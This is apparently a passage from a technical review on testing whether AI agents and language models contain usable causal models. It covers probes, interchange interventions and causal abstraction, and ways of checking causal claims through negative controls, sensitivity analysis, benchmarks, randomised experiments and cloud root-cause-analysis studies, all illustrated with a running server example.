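An agent's account can fail on details the agent didn't need to make the fix. In ACED-REPAIR, the account's score includes the marker and the decoys, but an agent can choose the right lever and dose without identifying either. Some of the 45% of working fixes that lacked a correct account may therefore come from agents with accurate but narrow causal models.

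How well an agent's account matches its behavior also depends on the account's form. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes a study in which people interacted with a three-variable system for 100 rounds, then estimated the probability of each outcome under each intervention and drew a causal graph. Their estimates predicted their choices well, but their graphs predicted neither their choices nor their estimates. In another study, two researchers turned people's written explanations of inflation into graphs and produced the same graph only 51% of the time. If one researcher's graph included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

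Language models may differ from people in this respect, but a tester can check by asking for the account in more than one form. The second agent in the opening table wrote that workers make slow responses more common. Suppose it also predicts 35% slow responses with the workers on and 60% with them off, and changes its choice when given new figures. It then has a usable model of what the workers do, although its written account is wrong.

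## Can a causal model be found inside the network?

If an agent has a usable model of the workers and neither its notes nor a stored program contains it, the model must be in the network. With an open network, researchers can record and alter all the internal activity. In the server agent's network they might find three different things:

- the current value of a variable, such as "traffic is high"
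- a stored fact, such as "extra workers speed up responses"
- a mechanism, which is a part of the network that computes the chance of a slow response from traffic and workers

Suppose engineers ask for the first time what would happen if they held the workers on during a surge. An agent could use the stored fact alone to predict that the workers would help. It would need the mechanism to predict that 60% of responses would be slow, or to handle a combination of settings that nobody has described before.

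### Reading information with probes

To build a probe for traffic, a researcher might write 1,000 prompts about the server, half of them with high traffic, and record the network's activity at one layer as it reads each prompt. This hidden state, h, is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

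P(traffic is high | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The researcher uses 800 of the prompts to fit the weights w and the constant b, and the other 200 to test the probe.

A probe that is right 99% of the time shows that the hidden state contains information about traffic, but not that later layers use it. Hidden states also contain information about a prompt's language, length and spelling, much of which makes no difference to the answer.

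A powerful probe can also learn the answers itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. The researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example by tossing a coin once for each company named in the prompts, and trains the probe again. If the probe learns the coin tosses almost as well as it learned the traffic level, its high score on traffic is weak evidence that the network represents traffic.

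A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may store the information in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case began in 2022, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network learned to predict legal next moves, although nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board.

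The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square. Linear probes did poorly at telling black discs from white ones, but non-linear probes did well. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to distinguish black from white, while the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe could read that easily.

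Li's team edited this board to test whether the network used it. They changed the hidden state until the probe read a flipped disc, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could produce. According to Richens and colleagues, the usual standard in such work is that the network should behave after the edit as if the world itself had changed.

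The edits are much better evidence than the probes alone. They show that the network represents the state of the board and uses that representation to work out the legal moves. They don't test whether the network models how a move changes the board, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. To test that, a researcher could flip a disc in the network's representation, give the network one more move, and check whether the right discs then flip in the representation.

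### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this kind of experiment into a definition. It treats both the network and a simpler algorithm as causal models, and asks whether interventions on one match interventions on the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. The two sides of the equation must be equal for every intervention for which ω is defined.

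Their example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result. In a small network that computes the same function, one hidden unit is positive when the first input is larger than the second, and another is positive when the second is larger than the first. Both units are zero when the inputs are equal, so the pair encodes the result of the first check.

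We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. If all four inputs are 1, both checks succeed and the output is 1. If we copy in the two units from a run where the first two inputs were 1 and 0, the algorithm predicts that the first check will fail and the output will be 0. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction after such a copy.

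A language model rarely stores a variable in just two units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard solution, distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state such that copying a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

How well this works depends on the variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, distributed alignment search scored 100% for the chosen answer to a multiple-choice question, but only 65% for the carried digit in two-digit addition. Copying the entire hidden state also scored 100% for the chosen answer, so the search's perfect score is weak evidence that it had isolated anything. For the carried digit, copying the entire state scored 45%, 20 points below the search. The carried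 digit is also more like the quantities in a causal model, since the network has to compute it from other variables.

### Copying traffic from one prompt to another

For the server, suppose two prompts both give the four rates of slow responses and ask for the chance of a slow response. In the first prompt, traffic is low and the workers are on, so the answer is 0.1. In the second, traffic is high and the workers are off, so the answer is 0.9. A researcher copies what seems to be the representation of traffic from the second prompt into the first. The answer then shows what the copy contained:

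| What the copy transferred | New answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 0.1 |
| Workers only | 0.3 |
| Traffic only | 0.6 |
| Both variables, or the finished answer | 0.9 |

If the network uses the mechanism for responses and the researcher has found the right place, the answer should be 0.6. If the workers were on in both prompts, the network's answer to the second prompt would also be 0.6, and the researcher couldn't tell whether they had copied the traffic level or the finished answer. A yes-or-no question such as "Will most responses be slow?" would also be a poor test, because a network that answers "yes" whenever traffic is high would pass.

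In a harder version, the scaling rule determines whether the workers are on. The first prompt now gives only low traffic and the rule's probabilities, so the answer is 0.26. After the copy, it should be 0.66, because high traffic also makes the workers more likely to be on. An answer of 0.84 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) would mean that the network had already computed the chance of workers being on from the low traffic and didn't update it.

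Neither version shows whether the network confuses correlation with causation, because on this server, seeing high traffic and forcing it have the same consequences. To test for confounding, the researcher has to copy the representation of the workers. Suppose the researcher gives the network the full model in a prompt, leaves the current traffic unstated, and asks what happens if engineers switch the workers off for every request. Copying in "on" should change the answer from 0.60 to 0.35. In a network that relies on the log's correlation, it would change the answer from 0.42 to 0.50. Such a network could still get a perfect interchange score when compared with a correlational algorithm, so a high score shows that a network follows a particular algorithm, which may not be a correct causal model of the server.

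These copies change only the values of variables, but the working definition also requires that changing a mechanism has the right effect. When the prompt states the rates, the researcher can test this by copying in a rate from another prompt and checking the answer in the same way. If the network learned the workers' effect during training, the mechanism is in its weights and is harder to find and alter.

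### Causal direction and yes-or-no answers

Some networks seem to contain the right causal answer but give the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on 80 CLadder questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, such as smoking preventing lung cancer. Ding and Zhang paired each question with a version that swapped cause and effect. They trained a linear probe only on ordinary questions, then applied it unchanged to the questions that contradict common sense.

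| Model | Probe correct | Yes-or-no answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% |

In a control task with arbitrary labels, similar probes averaged only 64–69%, so memorisation doesn't explain the high scores. Ding and Zhang conclude that a network that gives a wrong answer on a causal test may still contain the right information.

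Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended on the form of the question, a result that doesn't rely on probes. The model chose the correct causal direction 98.8% of the time when the two directions were options A and B, but answered "Did c cause e?" correctly only 26.3% of the time.

The probe results are harder to interpret. A score of 99.4% is 159 out of 160, which suggests that the probe's task was to tell the 80 questions from their 80 reversals. A probe could do that by detecting which variable the question presents as the cause, without any information about which one really is. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the question's format. They rely more on a second set of questions that separates direct causes from common causes and correlations. On the main version of that set, the probe and the models' yes-or-no answers were both always right, so the gap between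 them disappeared.

The wrong answers also don't seem to come from falling back on common sense, which would have scored near zero on these questions. Two of the nine models answered "yes" to every question and scored 47.5%, the share of questions for which "yes" was right.

Ding and Zhang also intervened on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the main direction in which the hidden states of paired questions differ reduced the difference between the two outputs by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But removing the main difference between two hidden states would make the outputs more alike whatever that difference represented. A method designed to erase all linearly readable information about the label reduced the output difference by only 22%. Pushing the hidden state along the main direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

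Copying the whole hidden state from a matching commonsense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. But the copied state came from near the end of the network, where it may already contain the chosen answer. This problem also affected *Vernier*.

The models are all small or from 2024. GPT-5.5 answered CLadder's anti-commonsense questions well when it reasoned first, so there may be little gap left to explain in the newest models. Outside researchers also can't probe models whose weights are private.

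### Readable long before it has any effect

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a readable variable starts to affect behaviour. The study used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task, and measured three things:

- how well a probe could read the target variable from the hidden state
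- how well the network's own output scores separated right answers from wrong ones
- how much the answer changed when Xun pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction, compared with random pushes of the same size

Xun scored the first two by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached at least 0.99 in every model by training step 1,000 of 143,000. The largest model's output started at 0.52 and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

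Pushes along the probe's direction did almost nothing. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, they were no more effective, averaged over tasks, than pushes in a random direction. In four others, all within the first 2,000 training steps, they moved the answer the wrong way. They helped significantly in only one combination, and that effect was gone by the next saved copy of the model. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 48.

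In most of these models, the probe's direction never became causal, although the paper's subtitle states that representations become readable before they become causal. Meanwhile, the variable's signal along that direction kept growing, by a factor of 57 in the largest model.

This clearly shows that an accurate probe doesn't necessarily provide a way to control the network's answers, but it is weaker evidence that the networks ignored the variable. The direction that best separates two groups of hidden states needn't be the one that later layers use, and Xun changed only one place in the network at a time. In the largest model, random pushes typically moved the answer score by about 0.03, twice the largest average effect of a probe-direction push in any model, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. The tasks were also narrow contrasts between answer formats, and a probe that works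 almost perfectly after less than 1% of training may be picking up something in the prompt's wording.

### Aligning any network with any algorithm

If a simple direction fails, a researcher may try a more flexible map from hidden states to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, this makes the test empty. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

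- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The server example shows why. The hidden state identifies the whole prompt, so a sufficiently complex map can read the traffic and the workers from it. After a copy, the map can compute the new answer, 0.6, and translate back into a hidden state that makes the network output it. The causal reasoning then happens in the map rather than in the network.

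Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem by experimenting on networks that couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

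Standard practice is moving toward non-linear methods. Arad and colleagues report that one raised the best score for locating the variable "country of a city" in Llama 3.1 from 64% to 78%. They caution that such a method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they call for more controls.

### Limits on the map, new cases and controls

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the network's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. A linear restriction would also miss any information that a network stores non-linearly.

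Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds a neuron that affects nothing to a network, then shows that a map can combine it with a direction the network does use. On the server, suppose the network stores traffic as −1 for low and +1 for high, and an idle neuron holds −3 on weekdays and +3 at weekends. A researcher copies the diagonal combination of the two, (idle + traffic) / √2, from a weekend prompt into a weekday prompt, both with low traffic. The traffic value becomes

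−1 + (3 − (−3)) / 2 = +2

and the network now responds as if traffic were high. The researcher might conclude that the network uses the day of the week to predict slow responses, although the neuron that records the day affects nothing.

A second reply is to test the map on interventions unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their non-linear map on different sets of names, its accuracy collapsed. Testing on new sentences with familiar names hadn't revealed the problem, so randomly splitting the data into training and test sets isn't enough. For the server, the test prompts should use rates, wording and combinations of settings that are absent from the data used to fit the map.

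Control tasks work for maps as well as for probes. The researcher can fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, or to a wrong algorithm. If a map aligns the server agent's network equally well with the true graph and with the graph in which workers attract traffic, the alignment doesn't show which graph the network contains. To tell them apart, the prompts must include cases where the two graphs predict different answers, such as 0.35 and 0.50 for workers kept on.

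Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect controls. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that interchange tests cover only internal states that real inputs produce. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each variable is in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that one network can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits.

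Sun and Toneva suggest comparing networks with each other. They built 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks use six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Their similarity measure, based on hidden states, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. A researcher could in principle compare an agent's network with others built to contain a particular causal model, but nobody has shown that this works for anything as complicated as an agent.

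### Does the test assume its conclusion?

Interpretability researchers say that a network has a world model if its behaviour changes consistently when they edit that model. Richens and colleagues also object that this test "risks circular reasoning", because an agent that behaves well under every intervention must already have a causal model, as Richens and Everitt proved in 2024.

The objection applies to anyone who assumes the consistency, but not to a researcher who tests for it, because the test can fail, as most of Xun's did. If the answer to the first server prompt stays at 0.1 after the copy, the researcher has learned something that the definition didn't guarantee. The theorem also concerns changes to the environment that the agent has information about, while an interchange intervention changes the network itself and gives it no information about the change, so good behaviour under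 one kind of change doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour under the other.

Richens and colleagues raise a related objection that is harder to answer. A person has to supply a probe's labels, so it can be unclear whether the causal model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Recovering a model from an agent's choices avoids this problem, but they say a probe may still succeed when that method fails because the agent plans badly.

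### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state what their causal claims about networks depend on, as economists do. They ask for five things:

- Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the method that is supposed to establish it.
- List the assumptions under which it does.
- Test at least one of them, or say what evidence would count against it.
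- Explain how the conclusion would change if they failed.

An audit of ten well-known papers found no section on such assumptions in any of them. Eight of the ten used a performance score in place of some or all of the missing argument. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find one in the main text. The case for disclosing these assumptions doesn't depend on the counts, because a high interchange score can come from a genuine match between the causal model and the network or from a map that created the match.

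In the traffic experiment, the researcher would claim that a particular part of the network carries the traffic level to the answer. This claim assumes that the copy changes only traffic, that the map found this representation rather than created it, and that the copy doesn't activate a route to the answer that the network doesn't normally use. An answer of 0.9 would count against the first assumption, and a good score on a network with random weights would count against the second. The third is harder to check, but one test is to remove the supposed representation of traffic during an ordinary run. If the answer still depends on traffic, the network has another route, and the researcher has at best found part of the mechanism.

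## How can causal claims be checked when the true structure is unknown?

A researcher who tests an agent on a simulated server can check its answers against the simulation's equations. Nobody has the equations for a real company's server, a living cell or an economy, so people have to check causal claims about them in other ways. This section lists the main ones from weakest to strongest.

| Check | On the server | What it can miss |
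|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Do the log and the stated assumptions determine the workers' effect? | false assumptions |
| Implied independences | Does the log show every independence that the graph implies? | reversed arrows |
| Negative controls and sensitivity analysis | Do the workers seem to affect something they can't affect? How strong would a hidden cause have to be? | confounders that the control doesn't share |
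| Results the agent can't have read | Does the agent predict the outcome of a later trial? | right predictions made for wrong reasons |
| New randomised experiment | What happens when a coin sets the workers? | effects under other conditions |

### Assumptions and independences

*CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, 2026) demonstrates a system that takes a dataset and returns a causal report. Given measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, the system chose the PC algorithm, built a graph and recommended two of the molecules, Akt and PKA, as priority targets for drug studies. The paper reports no test of the graph or the recommendation, and it leaves estimating the size of effects to future work.

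A reader could first check whether the recommendation follows from the assumptions. PC assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, and anyone applying it to a cell would have to defend that assumption. The server agent whose log has no traffic column fails this check when it says that workers raise the share of slow responses by 8 percentage points. Without further assumptions, its log is consistent with anything from a fall of 46 points to a rise of 54. The agent can pass the check by assuming that there are no hidden common causes, but its claim would still be wrong.

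A causal graph can also be checked against logged data. Suppose an agent's graph says that traffic affects whether the workers are on, and the workers affect the queue, with no other arrows. The queue is long 30% of the time with the workers on and 80% with them off. Because the workers are on more often in high traffic, the queue is long 40% of the time in high traffic and 70% in low traffic. The graph implies that this difference disappears among requests with the same worker setting. An engineer can check this in the log, and if the difference remains, the graph is missing something.

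If the association between traffic and the queue disappears once the workers are held fixed, the graph may still be wrong. Reversing the arrow from traffic to the workers gives a graph in which the workers attract traffic and also shorten the queue. This graph implies the same independence and no others, so it passes every test on the log that the original passes, however long the log is. But forcing the workers on would raise the share of high traffic from 50% to 80% under the reversed graph and leave it unchanged under the original. The log can rule out some graphs, such as one in which traffic and the queue both affect the workers but not each other, because traffic and the queue would then be unrelated overall.

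The graph of traffic, workers and responses is even harder to test because it has an arrow between every pair of variables. It therefore implies no independences that the data in a log could show to be false.

### Negative controls and hidden causes

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect should be zero. Suppose another machine sends images to the same visitors and doesn't use the workers. Images are slow 50% of the time in high traffic and 10% in low traffic. In the log, 42% of images are slow when the workers are on and 18% when the workers are off. The workers can't have caused this 24-point difference, so something else must be linked to both the workers being on and images being slow, and the 8-point difference in responses is suspect too. When the engineer compares images at equal traffic, the difference falls to zero.

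The control is valid only if the workers don't slow down the images. If the workers attract traffic, they do slow down the images, and the 24 points are a true effect. A control can also miss a confounder, such as a failing disk that affects responses but not images.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a hidden factor raises the chance of a slow response by d whether the workers are on or off, and is more common by p among requests with the workers on. It then biases the comparison by p × d. A factor that is 40 points more common with the workers on and adds 20 points could produce the whole 8-point difference in the log, since 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Heavy traffic is 60 points more common with the workers on and adds 55 points on average. The resulting bias of 33 points makes a true benefit of 25 points look like a harm of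 8.

The estimate adjusted for traffic is more robust. To erase the 25-point benefit, another hidden factor would have to be, for example, 50 points less common with the workers on and raise the chance of a slow response by 50 points. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made the same kind of argument about smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden factor that explained the whole association would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

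### Reproducing published analyses

A tester can use published studies as a substitute for an answer key, giving an agent a study's data and question and comparing its result with the published one. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 300 questions from research papers, textbooks and simulations. GPT-5-mini averaged 82% for choosing the right method on the textbook and simulated questions, but 54% on those from research papers. On the research papers, OpenAI's o3 named the right outcome 95% of the time and the right treatment 83%, but the right control variables only 52%. Models often defaulted to methods that capture correlation, much like the agent that reads 50% and 42% off the log.

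One question in the benchmark is how education affects earnings. People who stay in school longer differ in many other ways, so the original study used an instrument, a variable that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. The instrument was whether a person lived near a four-year college. The published estimate is 0.132, or roughly 13% higher wages per year of education, with a standard error of 0.049. The benchmark accepts answers within 5% of that, from 0.125 to 0.139, although the study's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.23. An agent can therefore fail with an estimate well inside that interval. An agent that passes has matched the published estimate, which could itself be wrong because living near a college might affect earnings in ways other than through education.

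Agents also make mistakes that produce no error message. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, had models analyse 100 simulated datasets with known reference estimates. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% failed, mostly because the estimate was more than 50% off. With a 10% tolerance, 27.2% failed. In 23 further cases, the models read about a real study and committed to a design before analysing simulated data with the same structure. They recovered the estimate and its standard error 15.0% of the time with their own designs and 51.5% of the time with the reference design and its conventions. Choosing the design was therefore a major difficulty, but the models still failed almost half the time when they were given the reference design.

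*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested only the choice of study design, using 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms. The researchers set aside 74 studies from 2025 to make it harder for models to answer from memory, though economists often circulate drafts years before publication. GPT-5.1, the best single model, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% on choosing the type of design. A group of cooperating agents raised the model's overall score to 0.665.

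The score of 49.3% is lower than the 57% an agent would have got by always choosing difference-in-differences, the design used in 42 of the 74 studies. This design compares the change over time in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. But the test measures agreement with what the researchers did, so it also penalises an agent for choosing a different design that would have worked as well.

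### Statistical pitfalls

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents 75 questions built around classic mistakes such as Simpson's paradox and studying only a selected group. The data are simulated, so the right answers are known. Each question comes in versions with progressively fewer hints, from one that names the confounder and asks for an adjustment to one that asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome, as a real user might.

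OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of ten models, earned 61% of the available points on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. When it could write and run code, it earned 57% and 33%. The largest gain from code in any single category was GPT-4.1's on confounding, from 17% to 47%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest ones, but the drop between the easiest and hardest questions shows how much naming the variable to worry about can inflate an agent's score.

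Du and colleagues also gave three models data about a drink and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was healthy when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it healthy every time. Each model was right in two of the four cases.

Renaming is a useful check even when nobody knows the true answer. An engineer can relabel the workers "accelerators" in one copy of the log and "throttles" in another, while keeping the description of how they operate the same. If the agent's estimate changes, it isn't coming from the data. The agent could still be reporting the misleading 8 points from the log if its estimate stays the same.

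### Results the agent can't have read

An agent might reproduce a published result from memory, so a stronger test is to have it predict results that appeared after its training data ended, without seeing them first. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data.

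This is good evidence that the model wasn't just reciting results. It is weaker evidence about causal models in general, because the experiments measured how people respond to messages, and a model trained on people's writing has seen an unusual amount of relevant material. Correlation also doesn't measure scale. It would still be 0.90 if every predicted effect were twice the real one, so for the server, a tester should ask for the two rates themselves.

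Forecasting ordinary events is a less direct test of causal claims, because someone can often forecast an event without knowing what causes it. Wu and Lu report that CauProphet's agent predicted unfolding news events more accurately than a baseline (28.6% compared with 21.3%).

### A new experiment

A randomised experiment tests the claim about the workers directly. The earlier rule of thumb gave about 60 requests at each setting. For the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, using each rate's own variance gives almost the same figure:

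n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.35)² ≈ 59

A typical result would be 21 slow responses out of 59 with the workers on and 35 out of 59 with them off. The 95% confidence interval for the workers' benefit then runs from about 6 to 41 percentage points. This excludes both zero and the 8-point harm estimated from the log, so 118 requests are enough to reject a correlational claim that no amount of log data would have corrected. The same requests also show the direction of causation between traffic and workers.

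The figure of 59 assumes a separate coin toss for each request. If one toss sets the workers for an hour, all the requests in that hour share the same surge or lull, so the engineer needs data from many hours, however many requests each hour contains. The experiment also measures an average over current traffic. It is too small to distinguish the 30-point benefit in high traffic from the 20-point benefit in low traffic, and it gives no information about a future software release.

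When there are many possible interventions, a tester can try some of them and check whether the agent's graph ranks the effective ones first. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) judged graphs this way in simulated societies of language-model agents, where nobody knows the true graph. The outcomes were political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages and how well the agents coordinated. The researchers ranked variables by how often a random walk through the graph visited them. The walk started at the outcome and repeatedly jumped back to it.

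For each of the three outcomes, on average, three of the top five interventions from CAMO's graphs worked. The best competing methods averaged 2, 2.5 and 1.3. CAMO's lead may come from better data, because it runs interventions in the simulator while it builds its graph, whereas several competitors used only records.

The ranking also tests only part of a graph. If an agent reversed the arrow between traffic and workers, both would still rank as causes of slow responses, ahead of anything irrelevant. The agent would pass the test and then recommend switching the workers off to reduce traffic. A stricter test would also score the direction and size of each predicted effect.

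### Faults with a known cause

Operators of cloud services sometimes break a component on purpose, which gives testers a real system with a known cause of failure. An agent has to trace the failure back to that cause from measurements, logs and records of calls between services. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests one such agent on 335 incidents with each of five models. Depending on the model, the agent correctly identified the component, time and reason together in only 3.9% to 12.5% of cases. It misread the data in 71% of runs and mistook a symptom for the cause in 40%. Prompts that warned it about these mistakes didn't help.

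Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design, because all five models made the same mistakes. One part of the agent plans the investigation but sees only summaries from another part that handles the data. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the design is at fault, by comparing the same agent with simpler ones on 90 incidents, using newer models.

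| Method | First answer names the faulty component |
|---|---|
| Codex, free to write its own analysis | 77% |
| Model free to query the data | 73% |
| Model given one package of evidence | 65% |
| Agent that Kim and colleagues tested | 43% |
| Largest statistical deviation, no language model | 39% |
| Causal-inference algorithm (CIRCA) | 18% |
| Causal-discovery algorithm (RCD) | 6% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

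The language-model figures are averages over three mid-tier models, except Codex's, which averages two. Codex reached 89% with GPT-6.1 Sol at a high reasoning setting. These scores aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 3.9–12.5%, because here the agent only has to name the component. The two algorithms built on causal methods did worse than picking the measurement that had risen most, so using an explicitly causal method does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

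In one incident, a service called inventory stopped receiving requests. It recorded no errors, while another service, cart, logged hundreds of refused calls. Two of the more scripted agents blamed cart. The three simpler methods identified inventory as the cause. But inventory's name appeared in the error message in cart's log, so an agent could solve this case by reading carefully, with little knowledge of how the services affect one another.

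Some incidents have an official cause that can't be identified from the data. Bi and colleagues screened 542 incidents and found 56 with no evidence of the fault in the records. An agent that fails on one of these 56 hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) therefore separates failures where the evidence was present from failures where no chain of evidence led to the official cause.

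Agents that find the evidence often draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *CTBench* (2026), a set of telecom faults that requires an exact answer, Codex with GPT-5.5 failed 66 of 126 tasks. It had often run the right commands and seen useful results, but left out one of several causes or blamed the wrong part. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), by contrast, describes agents that named the right component and cause with incomplete evidence, so a correct diagnosis doesn't always mean the agent traced the fault.

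### Approval by another model

Asking a second language model to review a causal claim is easy, but it provides less evidence than it seems to, because models that learned from the same text can make the same mistakes. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a reviewer approves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One approval raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Three approvals raise it to 98.5% if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but leave it at 80% if they always make the same mistakes.

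Models from different companies can make the same mistake. In an early version of their test, Zhang and colleagues found that two companies' models gave the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, because both had applied a standard routine to a truncated part of the data. An engineer who compared only those two answers would have taken the match as confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues also had four language models vote on the method and the direction of the effect in published papers, then asked a person to judge 30 of the papers without seeing the votes. Agreement between the person and the models was 0.61 on the method but only 0.29 on the direction, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The sample deliberately included many papers on which the models' votes had differed, so agreement would probably be higher on typical papers.

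Agreement with the literature has the same weakness. Du and colleagues gave models real data on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher success rate than women. Some models concluded that the funder was biased, and others suggested Simpson's paradox, with women applying more often in competitive fields. A more careful analysis supports neither answer, since women didn't apply disproportionately in those fields and the differences within each field could be chance. But the original study had concluded that gender contributed to success, and critics had replied that the gap was a case of Simpson's paradox, so a reviewer who checked either answer against the literature could have found a paper to support it.

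A second model is more useful when it contributes a new test instead of an opinion. If a second model reviewing the server agent's claim suggests looking at the images and reports a 24-point difference, the engineer can check that figure in the log without trusting either model.
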